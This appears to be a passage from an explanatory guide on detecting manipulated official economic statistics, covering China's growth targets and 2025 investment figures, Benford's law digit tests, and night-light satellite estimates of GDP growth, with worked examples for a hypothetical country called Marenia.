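Growth targets allow a sharper test. If nobody manages the results, about as many places should narrowly miss their targets as narrowly meet them. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, found that Chinese prefectures just met or beat their targets about five times as often as they just missed them, and provinces about four times as often.

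Kefan Chen's *Growth at the Margin* (2025) reports 1.5 to 2 times as many city results just above the target as would be expected without incentives. This can't be compared directly with the much larger figure from the other study, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose 100 cities would normally land just below the target and 100 just above, and 67 of the first group move above it. There would then be 167 cities just above the target, or 1.7 times the expected number, but about five times as many as the 33 left just below.

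To study how those cities met their targets, Chen combined firms' accounts with data on their energy use and pollution, which are harder to fake than sales. All of these jumped where a city just met its target, and he estimates that real activity explains more than 80 percent of the jump in firms' output. Some of the extra goods ended up in inventories, but goods made to help an official still count as output, even if nobody buys them. The estimate covers only manufacturing firms, and Chen doesn't rule out manipulation. Still, it means that a cluster of results just above a target is good evidence of political pressure but much weaker evidence of falsification.

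### China's investment figures of 2025

In 2025 two official Chinese investment series moved in opposite directions. One is fixed asset investment, a monthly series that the National Bureau of Statistics' *Investment in Fixed Assets from January to July 2025* defines as the value of work on building and buying fixed assets, including related expenses. The other is gross capital formation, the investment component of GDP.

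China's fixed asset investment grew by 4.2 percent in the first quarter, but by October it was 12.2 percent lower than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025*. Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 3.8 pct in 2025* (2026) reports a fall of 3.8 percent for the whole year. Capital formation nevertheless added 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth in the third quarter. A component's contribution is its share of GDP multiplied by its real growth, so if investment is about 40 percent of GDP, it must have grown by 0.9 / 0.4, or a little over 2 percent. The Economist's *China’s weak investment numbers may reflect politics, not performance* arrives at a similar rate.

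Rosen and colleagues write that this "makes no sense". Their own estimate of growth in 2025 is about half the official one, and investment accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference:

| Contribution to real growth, in points | Official, first three quarters | Rhodium Group, full year |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Capital formation | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
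| GDP growth | 5.2% | 2.5% to 3.0% |

The main reply is that the two series measure different things. *China's fixed asset investment*, an analysis by the consultancy Trivium China, puts the third-quarter fall in fixed asset investment at 6.6 percent. That rate is at current prices, and producer prices fell by 2.9 percent, so the real fall was a little under 4 percent. Fixed asset investment also includes land purchases, mergers and second-hand equipment, which capital formation leaves out. Trivium China attributes the rest of the gap to a sharp drop in these items.

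It gives no figures for them, but by a rough calculation, if they made up a fifth of fixed asset investment, they would have had to shrink by about 28 percent in real terms for everything else to have grown by 2.2 percent. The required drop is about 35 percent if fixed asset investment fell by 8 percent, as Rosen and colleagues estimate. They also report that land sales fell by more than 20 percent, so the explanation is possible. Capital formation also includes changes in inventories, which could have raised it. Rosen and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and note that the statistics bureau has not explained it.

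Alternatively, the GDP figure may be roughly right and the fixed asset investment figure wrong. Chen and colleagues found that in 2015 fixed asset investment exceeded the corresponding national accounts figure by 38 percent of GDP, far more than land and used equipment could explain. A deputy head of the statistics bureau said publicly in 2014 that local offices inflated the series. If they stopped, the series would fall even if the country built as much as before. The Economist cites Andrew Batson of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, who points out that the collapse does not show up consistently in related figures. Rosen and colleagues also question whether such a fast decline is reliable, but they see weakness elsewhere, such as in lending and new housing construction.

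Independent estimates don't settle the matter. Goldman Sachs and Citigroup put growth in 2024 at about the official 5 percent, but their agreement is weaker evidence the more their estimates relied on official data. Rhodium Group's much lower figure also rests on judgment, particularly about investment, the component in dispute.

The conflict has continued into 2026. Li (2026), in *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year*, reports that fixed asset investment fell by 7.2 percent from January to September, while GDP growth stayed within the target of 4.5 to 5 percent. Yu (2026), in *China’s Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens*, cites calculations by the news outlet Caixin that investment in October alone was 16.9 percent lower than a year earlier. The same report gives the official figure for January to October, a fall of 8.1 percent, which an agent could easily confuse with the figure for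 October alone.

The agent also has to check what the series includes. Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 4.1 pct in first five months* (2026) includes intellectual property products in the total and reports that they added 1.1 percentage points to its growth, so everything else subtracted 5.2 points. If an earlier release covered a narrower range of assets, comparing its total with the new one would give a wrong growth rate.

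### What the internal checks miss

A careful forger can pass all of these checks. Marenia's office could have raised consumption from 63 to 66 and investment from 27 to 29, so that the components added up to 112. Alternatively, it could have left nominal GDP at 107 and reported that prices fell by 0.6 percent, which again gives real growth of 7.7 percent. Only outside evidence, such as shop prices or sales records, could expose either version.

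China's figures for 2025 show that accounts adding up is little evidence that they are accurate. In the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*, consumption contributes 2.6 percentage points to growth, capital formation 0.8 and net exports 1.6. These add up to 5.0, which fits the quarterly growth rates of 5.4, 5.2, 4.8 and 4.5 percent. The dispute over investment arose only because the bureau also publishes a monthly series that it compiles differently.

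A government can prevent such disputes by publishing less. China's statistics bureau restricted access to the firm-level data from its industrial survey after 2007. In 2007 the large firms in the survey had reported more value added than the national accounts showed for all industrial firms, large and small. Outsiders can no longer repeat that comparison. The bureau also doesn't publish its corrected figures for individual provinces. Chen and colleagues suggest it may want to avoid a conflict with powerful local leaders. Prasad recalled a former senior official who had calculated his own measure of GDP and presented it to China's State Council. Two weeks later the bureau wrote to him that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

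An agent can easily mislead itself by using subtraction to fill in a missing series. The bureau does not report how much households and the government each contribute to growth. Rosen and colleagues estimated that households contributed 2.0 points in the first three quarters of 2025 and attributed the remaining 0.8 of the official 2.8 points to the government. They label both numbers as their own estimates. If an agent did the same without a label and later added up the components, the sum would match the official total because the agent had used that total to calculate one of them. The agent should record the series as unpublished and leave it out of the check.

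## Testing the digits with Benford's law

A forger can pass the internal checks by making Marenia's components add up to 112, but has to invent some of the numbers. According to *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026), people who fabricate figures tend to use all first digits about equally often. In many genuine collections of numbers, about 30 percent start with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, after the physicist Frank Benford, who described it in 1938. The economist Hal Varian suggested in 1972 that it could help expose fraud in socio-economic data.

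### Why ones are more common than nines

Benford's law gives the share of numbers whose first digit is d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | Expected share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% |
| 2 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 6.7% |
| 7 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 5.1% |
| 9 | 4.6% |

Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, explains the pattern with economic growth. An economy of 1 billion has to double before its first digit changes, but an economy of 9 billion has to grow by only 11 percent. At 7 percent a year, growing from 1 to 10 billion takes 34 years. The economy spends 10.2 of those years (30 percent) on figures that start with 1 and 1.56 years (4.6 percent) on figures that start with 9. A different growth rate would change the number of years but not the percentages.

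Figures from a single year can also follow the law if they spread over several orders of magnitude, for instance from thousands to billions. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase covers the same distance, and numbers that start with 1 take up 30.1 percent of it. About 30 percent of the figures will therefore start with 1 if they are spread fairly smoothly over several tenfold increases. Figures in a narrow range, such as 400 to 600, don't follow the law because none of them start with 1.

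### The test on 500 budget entries

Suppose Marenia's finance ministry publishes a budget with 500 entries, from small grants to the national pension bill. The agent takes the first digit of each entry that isn't zero and counts how often each digit occurs. It multiplies the Benford shares by 500 to get the expected counts, and then calculates the chi-square statistic:

χ² = sum over all nine digits of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

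| First digit | Observed | Expected | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 150.5 | 6.19 |
| 2 | 84 | 88.0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 58 | 62.5 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 50 | 48.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 45 | 39.6 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 43 | 33.5 | 2.71 |
| 7 | 36 | 29.0 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 34 | 25.6 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 30 | 22.9 | 2.22 |

The contributions add up to a chi-square statistic of 16.9. If the entries were independent and followed Benford's law, the statistic would exceed 15.5 only 5 percent of the time. This threshold comes from the chi-square distribution with eight degrees of freedom, because eight of the counts and the total determine the ninth. The budget therefore fails the test at the usual 5 percent level.

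The ministry's budget has fewer amounts starting with 1, and more starting with high digits, than Benford's law predicts, as it would if someone had made up part of it. But a genuine budget could show the same pattern if the ministry paid many standard grants of 60,000 or 80,000.

### Why very large sets almost always fail

The statistic depends on the number of figures, N, as well as on their digits:

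χ² = N × sum of (observed share − expected share)² / expected share

Suppose 30.6 percent of the figures start with 1 instead of 30.1, 4.1 percent start with 9 instead of 4.6, and the other digits match exactly. With 500 figures, χ² is 0.3. With 100,000 it is 63, far above the threshold, although the deviation is equally small. Real data never follow the law perfectly, so a large enough set will almost always fail the test.

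Cerqueti and Lupi (2022) give real examples in *Severe Testing of Benford's Law*. The populations of 19,509 US cities and towns have a χ² of 17.5, about the same as Marenia's budget, but their digit shares differ from the expected ones by only 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points in the budget. For about 967,000 Oklahoma state expenses, the average difference is only 0.25 points, but χ² is 956.

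Auditors often use this average difference, called the mean absolute deviation, instead of χ². Under a common rule, a set of figures fails if the difference is above 1.5 points. Cerqueti and Lupi show that the average difference also depends on the number of figures, because small sets deviate more by chance. By their formula, a set of 100 figures that follow the law would typically have an average difference of 2.3 points, and so would fail.

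Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, proposes a measure that is easier to interpret. It starts with a set that follows the law and asks what share of the figures one would have to replace, using numbers with evenly spread first digits, to get the same χ². For Marenia's budget the answer is about 20 percent, and for the US towns it is 3.5 percent. He also calculates how large this share must be before the expected χ² reaches the 5 percent threshold:

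| Number of figures | Share of replaced figures |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

With 100 figures, someone could invent a third of them and would probably still pass.

### Greece and the EU's deficit data

The best-known application to official statistics is *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, which Bernhard Rauch and three colleagues published in 2011, after the Greek scandal became public. They tested figures relevant to the EU's deficit rules that the 27 member states had reported to Eurostat. Muller (2011) reports in *How Benford's law could have prevented the Greek disaster* that they used 130 figures per country per year over eleven years, including total debt, government cash reserves and civil servants' pensions.

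Greece's data deviated most from Benford's law. According to Harford, the data from Romania, Latvia and Belgium were also abnormal, while those from Portugal, Italy and Spain were not. The Greek figures were oddest in 2000, just before the country joined the euro. According to *Could data science have saved Greece* (Elliott, 2015), the researchers saw the ranking as evidence that the test can detect manipulation.

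The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. Some country has to come last, and a known offender would do so by chance one time in 27. The result for 2000 is based on only 130 figures, so about 35 percent of them would have to be invented for the expected χ² to reach the threshold. Italy's clean result is not very reassuring, since its government also faced accusations of doctoring budget figures before the country joined the euro. Greece also left military spending out of its accounts, and this omission need not have produced any odd digits.

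A follow-up study, *Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014), has a better design because it compares each country's deficit data with its social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. The social security data were considerably closer to Benford's law in 26 of the 27 countries. The researchers conclude that governments widely report incorrect deficit data, but such a uniform result could also mean that deficit data naturally fit the law less well.

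### Governments with a reason to lie

Michalski and Stoltz (2013), in *Do countries falsify economic data strategically?*, reasoned that a government that depends on foreign money or defends a fixed exchange rate should be more tempted to falsify bad figures, because it has much to lose if they scare investors away. They tested this with the balance of payments, the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. Their data covered 103 countries from 1989 to 2007 and contained 69,287 first digits.

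The data overall followed Benford's law. When Michalski and Stoltz grouped the figures by the countries' circumstances, those from countries with fixed exchange rates failed the test and those from countries with floating rates passed. The table gives some of their other results for a more complete sample of 66 countries. The p-value is the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one observed if the figures followed the law. A country has a current account deficit when it pays more to the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers than it receives.

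| Group | p-value |
|---|---|
| Current account deficit | 0.2% |
| Fixed exchange rate and budget deficit | 0.02% |
| Fixed exchange rate and budget surplus | 70.6% |
| Current account deficit and budget deficit | 0.007% |

These p-values assume independent figures, which is unrealistic. If a country's trade deficit starts with a 4 in one quarter, it will often start with a 4 in the next, so the test rejects Benford's law too easily. Michalski and Stoltz found that even randomly chosen groups of countries often failed for this reason. They therefore drew a tenth of each group's figures at random, tested only those, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how often the test rejected, and the groups that failed in the table still failed.

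The main results mostly held when Michalski and Stoltz left out the countries with the least effective governments, so poor statistical offices are not an obvious explanation. Contrary to their theory, though, countries that adopted the euro had digits consistent with Benford's law in the five years before they joined, when they had to meet the entry criteria, and inconsistent with it afterwards. The method also can't identify which country falsified its data, when or by how much.

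### Why failure need not mean bad data

*Benford's Law and Macroeconomic Data Quality* (Gonzalez-Garcia and Pastor, 2009), an IMF paper, compared digit test results with the IMF's own ratings of data quality. Most series conformed to Benford's law, but the failures did not match the ratings. For example, Finland's and Japan's GDP series failed, although the IMF rated both countries' data highly.

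Gonzalez-Garcia and Pastor attribute such failures to structural breaks, which are lasting shifts in the level or growth of a series. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year needs 35 years to get from 100 to 200 billion, so 20 years of genuine GDP figures can all start with 1. If a boom or a change of method then lifts the series from 150 to 300 billion, no figure starts with 2. They conclude that a failed test is not a reliable sign of poor data.

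Michalski and Stoltz object that the IMF paper used annual data, which gave it few observations, and did not correct for similar figures in successive years. They also consider the mismatch with the quality ratings compatible with strategic lying, presumably because a government can falsify a good statistical office's output too. This is a fair defence of testing large groups of countries, but the IMF paper's warning still applies in full to an analyst testing one country's GDP series.

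### Thirteen indicators in six countries

One response to these problems is to take a Benford result seriously only if other tests agree. Singh, Hazarika and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Patterns*, did this for 13 economic indicators in India, the Philippines, Thailand, France, Britain and the United States from 2000 to 2023. They combined Benford's law with three other methods:

- Grubbs' test checks whether the most extreme value is too far from the average, measured in standard deviations.
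- The Chow test checks whether a series behaves differently before and after a given date.
- DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups data points that lie close together and marks isolated ones as outliers.

Singh and colleagues accepted an anomaly when several methods pointed to it. Many anomalies coincided with political transitions or unstable institutions, and the researchers stress the risks for data in developing economies.

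This approach should remove some chance findings, but the methods can raise the same false alarm. A real financial crisis can produce an extreme value, a break and an isolated point at once, and breaks can also make a series fail the Benford test. Political upheaval often disrupts the economy as well as the statistical office. A digit test also has little data to use, because 13 annual indicators over 24 years give at most 312 figures per country. Agreement between the methods is a good reason to investigate a period, but it does not distinguish falsified figures from a turbulent economy.

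### Which figures to test

| Data | Suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of budget entries or trade flows | Yes | They spread over several orders of magnitude |
| GDP growth, inflation, interest rates | No | They cluster around typical values |
| Unemployment rates, deficits as a percentage of GDP | No | Their range is too narrow |
| Price and production indices | No | Their level depends on an arbitrary base year |
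| Tables with fewer than about 110 figures | No | The expected number of nines is below 5 |

China's quarterly growth rates for 2025, for example, all start with 4 or 5, but that isn't evidence that they are true or false. A narrow range can be a problem for levels too. Paldam (2010), in *A check of Maddison's gdp data*, ran into "range problems" with historical estimates of GDP per person.

The agent should test figures as the office published them, at current prices. Nye and Moul (2007) found that the GDP data of OECD countries followed Benford's law while those of some developing countries did not, but also that standard adjustments can stop data from following it. The agent should leave out any number it can't trace to a tool return, since a figure the language model made up would be treated as evidence against the statistical office.

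Some kinds of falsification pass a Benford test even when the data are ideal for it. If Marenia's finance ministry multiplied all 500 budget entries by 1.1, many first digits would change, but a budget that followed Benford's law before would still follow it. For the same reason, analysts can convert figures into another currency before testing them.

A forger can also choose numbers that fit Benford's law. *Anomaly detection under Benford's law* describes traders in an EU country whose customs declarations passed the first-digit test but looked highly suspicious under tests designed to catch forgers who know about that test. Such results don't prove fraud, but they show that normal first digits don't guarantee honest data.

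The test is useless for Marenia's national accounts. The table of components and GDP has 12 figures, of which four start with 1, six with 2 and two with 6. The expected number of nines is only 0.5, so if an agent calculated χ² from these counts, the result (14.4, just below the threshold) would be meaningless. The six figures for year 2, when the accounts don't add up, also have the same first digits as the six for year 1, when they do. Replacing the published total of 112 with 107 wouldn't change any first digit.

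## Comparing reported growth with night lights

A careful forger can pass both the internal checks and a digit test, so an analyst also needs evidence from outside the statistical office, such as the light that satellites record at night. The data cover almost every inhabited place, including countries that publish hardly any statistics, and no government can revise them. But night light is a noisy measure of growth and works much better for groups of countries over many years than for one country in one year.

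### What the satellites record

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, introduced night lights as a measure of economic growth. They used images from US Air Force weather satellites, whose digital archive goes back to 1992. The Air Force designed the sensors to detect clouds by moonlight, but they also pick up the lights of towns. Each satellite observed every place on earth at some point between 8:30 and 10 pm local time. Government scientists then removed nights with clouds, bright moonlight, late summer sunsets, northern lights or forest fires, and averaged the rest, about 39 nights a year for a typical place. The result is a grid of squares, each with a brightness between 0 and 63 and an area of a little under one square kilometre at the equator.

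Light grows with output because people need it for almost everything they consume in the evening and for many kinds of investment. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's GDP rose by 119 percent and its average brightness by 72 percent, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7 percent. During the 1998 financial crisis, Indonesia's brightness fell by 6 percent and its GDP by 13 percent. The images can also show very local changes. The town of Ilakaka in Madagascar was dark until 1998, when people found sapphires nearby, and it grew steadily brighter over the next five years.

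The level of light is a poor guide to income. Bangladesh is on average twice as bright as Canada, because most of Canada is empty. Henderson and colleagues compared growth in light with growth in GDP to remove the effect of lasting differences in geography and habits.

### From light to growth

Their framework assumes that both measures contain errors:

reported growth = true growth + error in the accounts

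growth in light = β × true growth + noise

To predict growth from light, they estimated how much reported GDP changes when light changes:

reported growth = ψ × growth in light + error

For 188 countries from 1992 to 2008, ψ was 0.28. For low- and middle-income countries it was about 0.3, so 10 percent more light went with about 3 percent more GDP. (The estimates also include a separate term for each country and each year, which becomes important below.)

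An elasticity of 0.3 looks low, because Henderson and colleagues also estimate that in the long run light grows slightly faster than true output, with β at 1.15. The difference comes from noise. Some of the measured growth in light is due to the sensors, or to a shift towards industries that happen to use more light, and a good prediction has to discount it:

ψ = (1 / β) × (variance of light growth due to true growth / total variance of light growth)

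Their estimates give 0.87 × 0.36, or 0.31, so only about a third of the variation in light growth reflected differences in true growth, even over 13 years.

Henderson and colleagues then combined the prediction with the official figure:

composite = w × reported growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from light

w = error variance of the prediction / (error variance of the prediction + error variance of reported growth)

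The less reliable the accounts, the lower the weight w on reported growth. For the 30 countries with the worst World Bank ratings for statistical capacity, w was 0.48, so the two measures counted about equally. For 83 low- and middle-income countries with better ratings it was 0.85. A selection of their results for the 30 countries shows average growth per year from 1992–93 to 2005–06:

| Country | Reported | Predicted from light | Composite |
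|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Vietnam | 7.6% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Angola | 7.0% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Liberia | 6.8% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Burundi | −0.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The composite was higher than reported growth in 13 of the 30 countries. Burundi went through a civil war in this period, and its statisticians probably missed much of the economy. So a gap between night lights and reported GDP can come from weak statistics as well as from falsification.

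Myanmar's gap is harder to interpret than it looks because the low ψ keeps predictions within a narrow range. By the study's equation, Myanmar's light would have had to grow almost fifteenfold in 13 years to predict growth of 10 percent a year. A country that accurately reported such growth would therefore almost certainly seem to exaggerate. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge the general pattern, and they had other reasons to distrust Myanmar's figures, such as its closed economy and its government's motive to exaggerate.

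### The calculation for Marenia

Suppose Marenia has a poor rating for its statistics, and its light grew by 10 percent in year 2. The basic calculation is:

predicted growth = 0.3 × 10% = 3%

composite = 0.48 × 7.7% + 0.52 × 3% = 5.3%

An agent that secretly averages Marenia's two GDP totals, 107 and 112, also gets 5.3 percent by coincidence. The average is a legitimate estimate only if the agent labels it as its own and gives the weights; otherwise the user would see another smoothed figure.

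The composite also has a weakness as a test for falsification. Henderson and colleagues designed it for errors that are as likely to be positive as negative, but a government that exaggerates makes errors in one direction. If Marenia's office did inflate its growth rate, the composite still includes 48 percent of the exaggeration. An analyst who suspects falsification should look at the 3 percent and the 7.7 percent separately.

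The 3 percent is a simplification, because the elasticity shows how much more a country grows if its light increases by 10 percent than if its light doesn't change, and a country whose light doesn't change can still grow. In the long-run estimate for low- and middle-income countries, unchanged light corresponded to growth of about 2.8 percent a year. If Marenia had been one of these countries in those years, the prediction would have been 6.1 percent and the composite 6.9 percent. The 2.8 percent partly reflects differences between the satellites of 1992 and 2005, so an agent can't apply it to another period and should instead estimate the relationship from other countries' data for that period.

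Other reasonable choices change the composite as well:

| Assumption | Composite for Marenia |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 5.3% |
| Growth with unchanged light added | 6.9% |
| Marenia has better accounts (w = 0.85) | 7.0% |
| Highest weight for poor accounts (w = 0.56) | 5.6% |
| Lowest weight for poor accounts (w = 0.26) | 4.2% |

The weights depend on an assumption about how much of the variation in reported growth is real in the countries with better accounts, which the data can't confirm. Henderson and colleagues assumed 90 percent, and the last two lines of the table show the results with 100 and 60 percent.

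The composite is also subject to random error. The variances in the study imply that, for a country with poor accounts, this error is typically about 1 percentage point a year when growth is averaged over 13 years, so a 95 percent range is about 2 points either way. Myanmar's composite of 6.5 percent has a range of 4.5 to 8.5 percent, which excludes the official 10 percent. If Marenia's figures were 13-year averages, its basic composite would have a range of 3.3 to 7.3 percent, and the official rate would be just above it. Including the growth that occurs when light is unchanged would shift the range to 4.9 to 8.9 percent, which contains the official rate.

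Night lights measure growth less precisely over a single year than over longer periods. Even after Henderson and colleagues allowed for each country's own trend, annual reported GDP typically differed from the level implied by the lights by about 8 percent in countries with poor accounts and 5 percent in those with the best. Some of this gap persists from one year to the next and so cancels out of the growth rate. But the agent has only one year of data for Marenia, where the lights imply growth of 3 percent and the official rate is 7.7 percent. It should report that the light data are too imprecise to confirm or contradict the official rate. The 3 percent is close to the 2.9 percent implied by Marenia's published components, but with errors this large the match is only weak evidence.

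### Do autocracies overstate growth?

With many countries, much of the noise averages out. Henderson and colleagues remarked that Myanmar's regime "would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth", but they did not test the idea more widely. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested it for autocracies in general. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, he used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He took GDP from the World Bank, light from the same Air Force satellites, and political freedom from the yearly index of the organisation Freedom House. In simplified form, his equation is:

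ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(light) + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes whatever affects all countries at once, such as a new satellite. The key number, c, shows whether the same growth in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Suppose the elasticity is 0.3 in democracies and 0.4 in autocracies. If light grows by 10 percent in both, democracies report about 3 percent growth and autocracies about 4. If autocracies only had a higher average level of GDP for a given amount of light, c would not change.

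Martinez found that c was positive and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. This is a percentage of the growth rate, so an autocracy that really grew by 2 percent would report 2.7 percent. An earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017, revised April 2018), covered 179 countries up to 2008 and put the overstatement in the most autocratic regimes at 15 to 30 percent. The estimate therefore depends somewhat on the sample and method.

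A positive c doesn't prove falsification, because light and output may be related differently in autocracies for other reasons. In the 2018 version, Martinez checked many of these reasons, including the mix of industries, urbanisation, access to electricity, initial income and the capacity of the statistical office. None explained the result. He also found that the gap was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election, when a government has more to gain from exaggerating.

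The most persuasive of these tests uses eligibility for foreign aid. Very poor countries can get grants and cheap loans from the International Development Association, part of the World Bank, as long as their income per person stays below a threshold. A government that exaggerates its country's income could lose this aid. Among countries that were eligible at the start, Martinez found the gap only after they had crossed the threshold and no longer had this reason not to exaggerate. There is no obvious reason for the relationship between light and true output to change at that point.

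He also looked at the components of GDP and found the gap in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information. He did not find it in household consumption, exports or imports, which statisticians can check against surveys or trading partners' records. This fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that the excess in China's provincial GDP was in investment.

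The component test also helps answer an objection based on Henderson and colleagues' formula for ψ. If true growth varies more in autocracies, more of the variation in their night lights reflects true growth, and the elasticity rises even if every government is honest. With the study's long-run estimates, doubling the variance of true growth would raise ψ from 0.31 to 0.46, an increase of almost half. But more variable growth should also raise the elasticity of consumption, and Martinez found no gap there. The case for manipulation is therefore fairly strong, although the 35 percent may include some differences unrelated to it.

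Martinez found no gap among countries that subscribe to the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of data quality rules for countries that want to borrow on international markets. Subscribing may deter governments from falsifying figures, or governments with honest figures may be more willing to subscribe. Later revisions of GDP did not remove the gap, so waiting for revised figures would not solve the problem.

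### Why the average cannot correct one country

The 35 percent estimate is an average for a group of autocracies that may behave very differently from one another. An agent might use it to correct a single country's growth, dividing Marenia's 7.7 percent by 1.35 to get 5.7 percent, but the result would look more precise than a group average can justify.

Suppose ten autocracies all grew by 4 percent, but only five reported this honestly and the other five reported 6.8 percent. The average reported rate would be 5.4 percent, which is 35 percent above the true rate. Dividing each reported rate by 1.35 would give about 3 percent for the honest countries and about 5 percent for the dishonest ones, so the correction would be wrong for all ten. To judge whether Marenia inflated its figure, an analyst would need to know how common falsification is among similar countries and have some evidence about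 Marenia itself.

The correction also gives strange results in a recession. It would turn a reported fall of 2 percent into a fall of 1.5 percent, which would mean the government had exaggerated the recession.

Correcting whole groups makes more sense if the aim is to see how much manipulation could matter. In the 2018 version of Martinez's paper, only 4 of the 20 countries with the highest reported growth from 1992 to 2008 were classified as free by Freedom House. After the correction, 9 of the top 20 were free. Individual countries' places in this ranking are much less certain.

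### New satellites and old elasticities

The Air Force programme (DMSP) has well-known faults. Its brightness scale stops at 63, so the data can't show the centres of bright cities getting brighter. Light from a town spills over into neighbouring squares. The satellites also age, and nobody recorded when operators changed the sensitivity of the sensors.

Newer satellites carry an instrument called VIIRS, which has provided usable data since 2012. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) note in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* that VIIRS locates light 45 times more precisely than the older DMSP. It also observes the earth at about 1:30 a.m., when most evening consumption is over, and uses a different scale from DMSP. An agent that subtracts a DMSP value for one year from a VIIRS value for the next would get a meaningless growth rate.

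In *Illuminating the Global South*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) combined DMSP and VIIRS data into one series from 1992 to 2023. They first corrected the DMSP data for spilled light and for the upper limit on the brightness its sensors could record. They then trained a machine learning model on images from 2013, the one full year that both systems cover, to predict DMSP readings from VIIRS data, and applied it to later years. Their corrections help most when researchers compare small areas and make little difference for large regions, so sensor faults are a smaller problem for estimating national GDP than for estimating a district's. Martinez used only DMSP data, and his year effects remove any change that affects all countries equally.

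The elasticity is a more serious problem. Gibson and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that borrowed an elasticity from elsewhere, often the 0.3 of Henderson and colleagues, to turn changes in light into changes in GDP. They then estimated elasticities themselves for three countries, both for small areas (counties or districts) and for whole provinces or states. With one version of the VIIRS data for 2012 to 2019, they got:

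| Country | Small areas | Provinces or states |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Indonesia | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| United States | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The estimate for US states is so imprecise that it could be zero. Light in the United States has been declining, possibly because of new types of lamps and concern about light pollution, while GDP has grown by about 2 percent a year. Marenia's 10 percent increase in light would imply growth of 6.6 percent with the elasticity for China's provinces and 0.7 percent with the one for US states.

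Gibson and colleagues also found that nearly all of the relationship in US counties came from growth in the lit area rather than from lit places getting brighter. The data therefore pick up a new suburb but may miss a factory that adds a second shift under existing lamps. Gibson and colleagues point out that the original study's headline R², the share of variation in GDP that the regression explains, includes variation explained by the year effects. Without those effects, R² falls from 0.77 to 0.21. Henderson and colleagues report the lower figure too, but less prominently.

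These results show that the national elasticity of 0.3 is an average over very different places, and that nobody should apply it to a single city or province without checking. They don't refute it, since Gibson and colleagues studied regions within three countries. They also show why Martinez needed so many controls. A 35 percent exaggeration is far too small to explain the difference between China's 0.66 and America's 0.07, so other influences on the elasticity can easily be bigger than the effect he was looking for.

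### Farms, poor regions and gas flares

Farming adds to GDP but produces almost no light that a satellite can see. According to Gibson and colleagues, the elasticity for farm output is about a tenth of that for urban activity. They also describe an experiment in which researchers lit dark wilderness with a bank of 1,000-watt lamps, and the DMSP satellites detected the light on only half of the nights. If Marenia's growth came from a good harvest, its light could stay flat even though the GDP growth was real.

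Night lights are especially hard to use in the countries where analysts most need an alternative to official figures. More than 99 percent of the grid squares in Mozambique and Madagascar are completely dark. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 31 percent of all recorded light comes from areas where oil companies burn off natural gas, mostly in Nigeria. An analyst should remove these areas before calculating growth, because an oil field that starts burning more gas would otherwise look like a growing city.

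Chiovelli and colleagues compared their corrected night-light series with household surveys from 34 African countries, censuses from Mozambique, and village data from Indonesia and India. Brighter places had more wealth, education and electricity, and changes in light over time were correlated with changes in these measures. They describe the relationship as strong but "far from perfect". The comparison supports using light to study development in poor places. It gives weaker support for using light to judge GDP growth in a single year, because schooling and household wealth change slowly, while a harvest can change GDP quickly.

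### Corruption in post-Communist countries

Martinez's explanation centres on political freedom. Prabakaran and Ashyrov, in *Remote sensing the lie*, which appeared in April 2026, looked at corruption instead, in post-Communist countries from 1996 to 2020. For each country and year they calculated:

gap = ln(real GDP) − ln(light)

They then tested whether the gap shrinks as a country controls corruption better, as measured by a World Bank index that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. A one-point improvement was associated with a gap 25 to 29 percent smaller. The effect was stronger outside the European Union, and EU members showed little sign of a systematic gap. Across all countries, the result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weak evidence.

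Political freedom made no difference in this sample. Prabakaran and Ashyrov suggest that freedom varies too little among these countries, or that corruption matters more directly. The study therefore doesn't contradict Martinez or confirm his result for this region. It does confirm the problem with farming, because the gap was 4.6 percent larger when agriculture's share of GDP was one percentage point higher.

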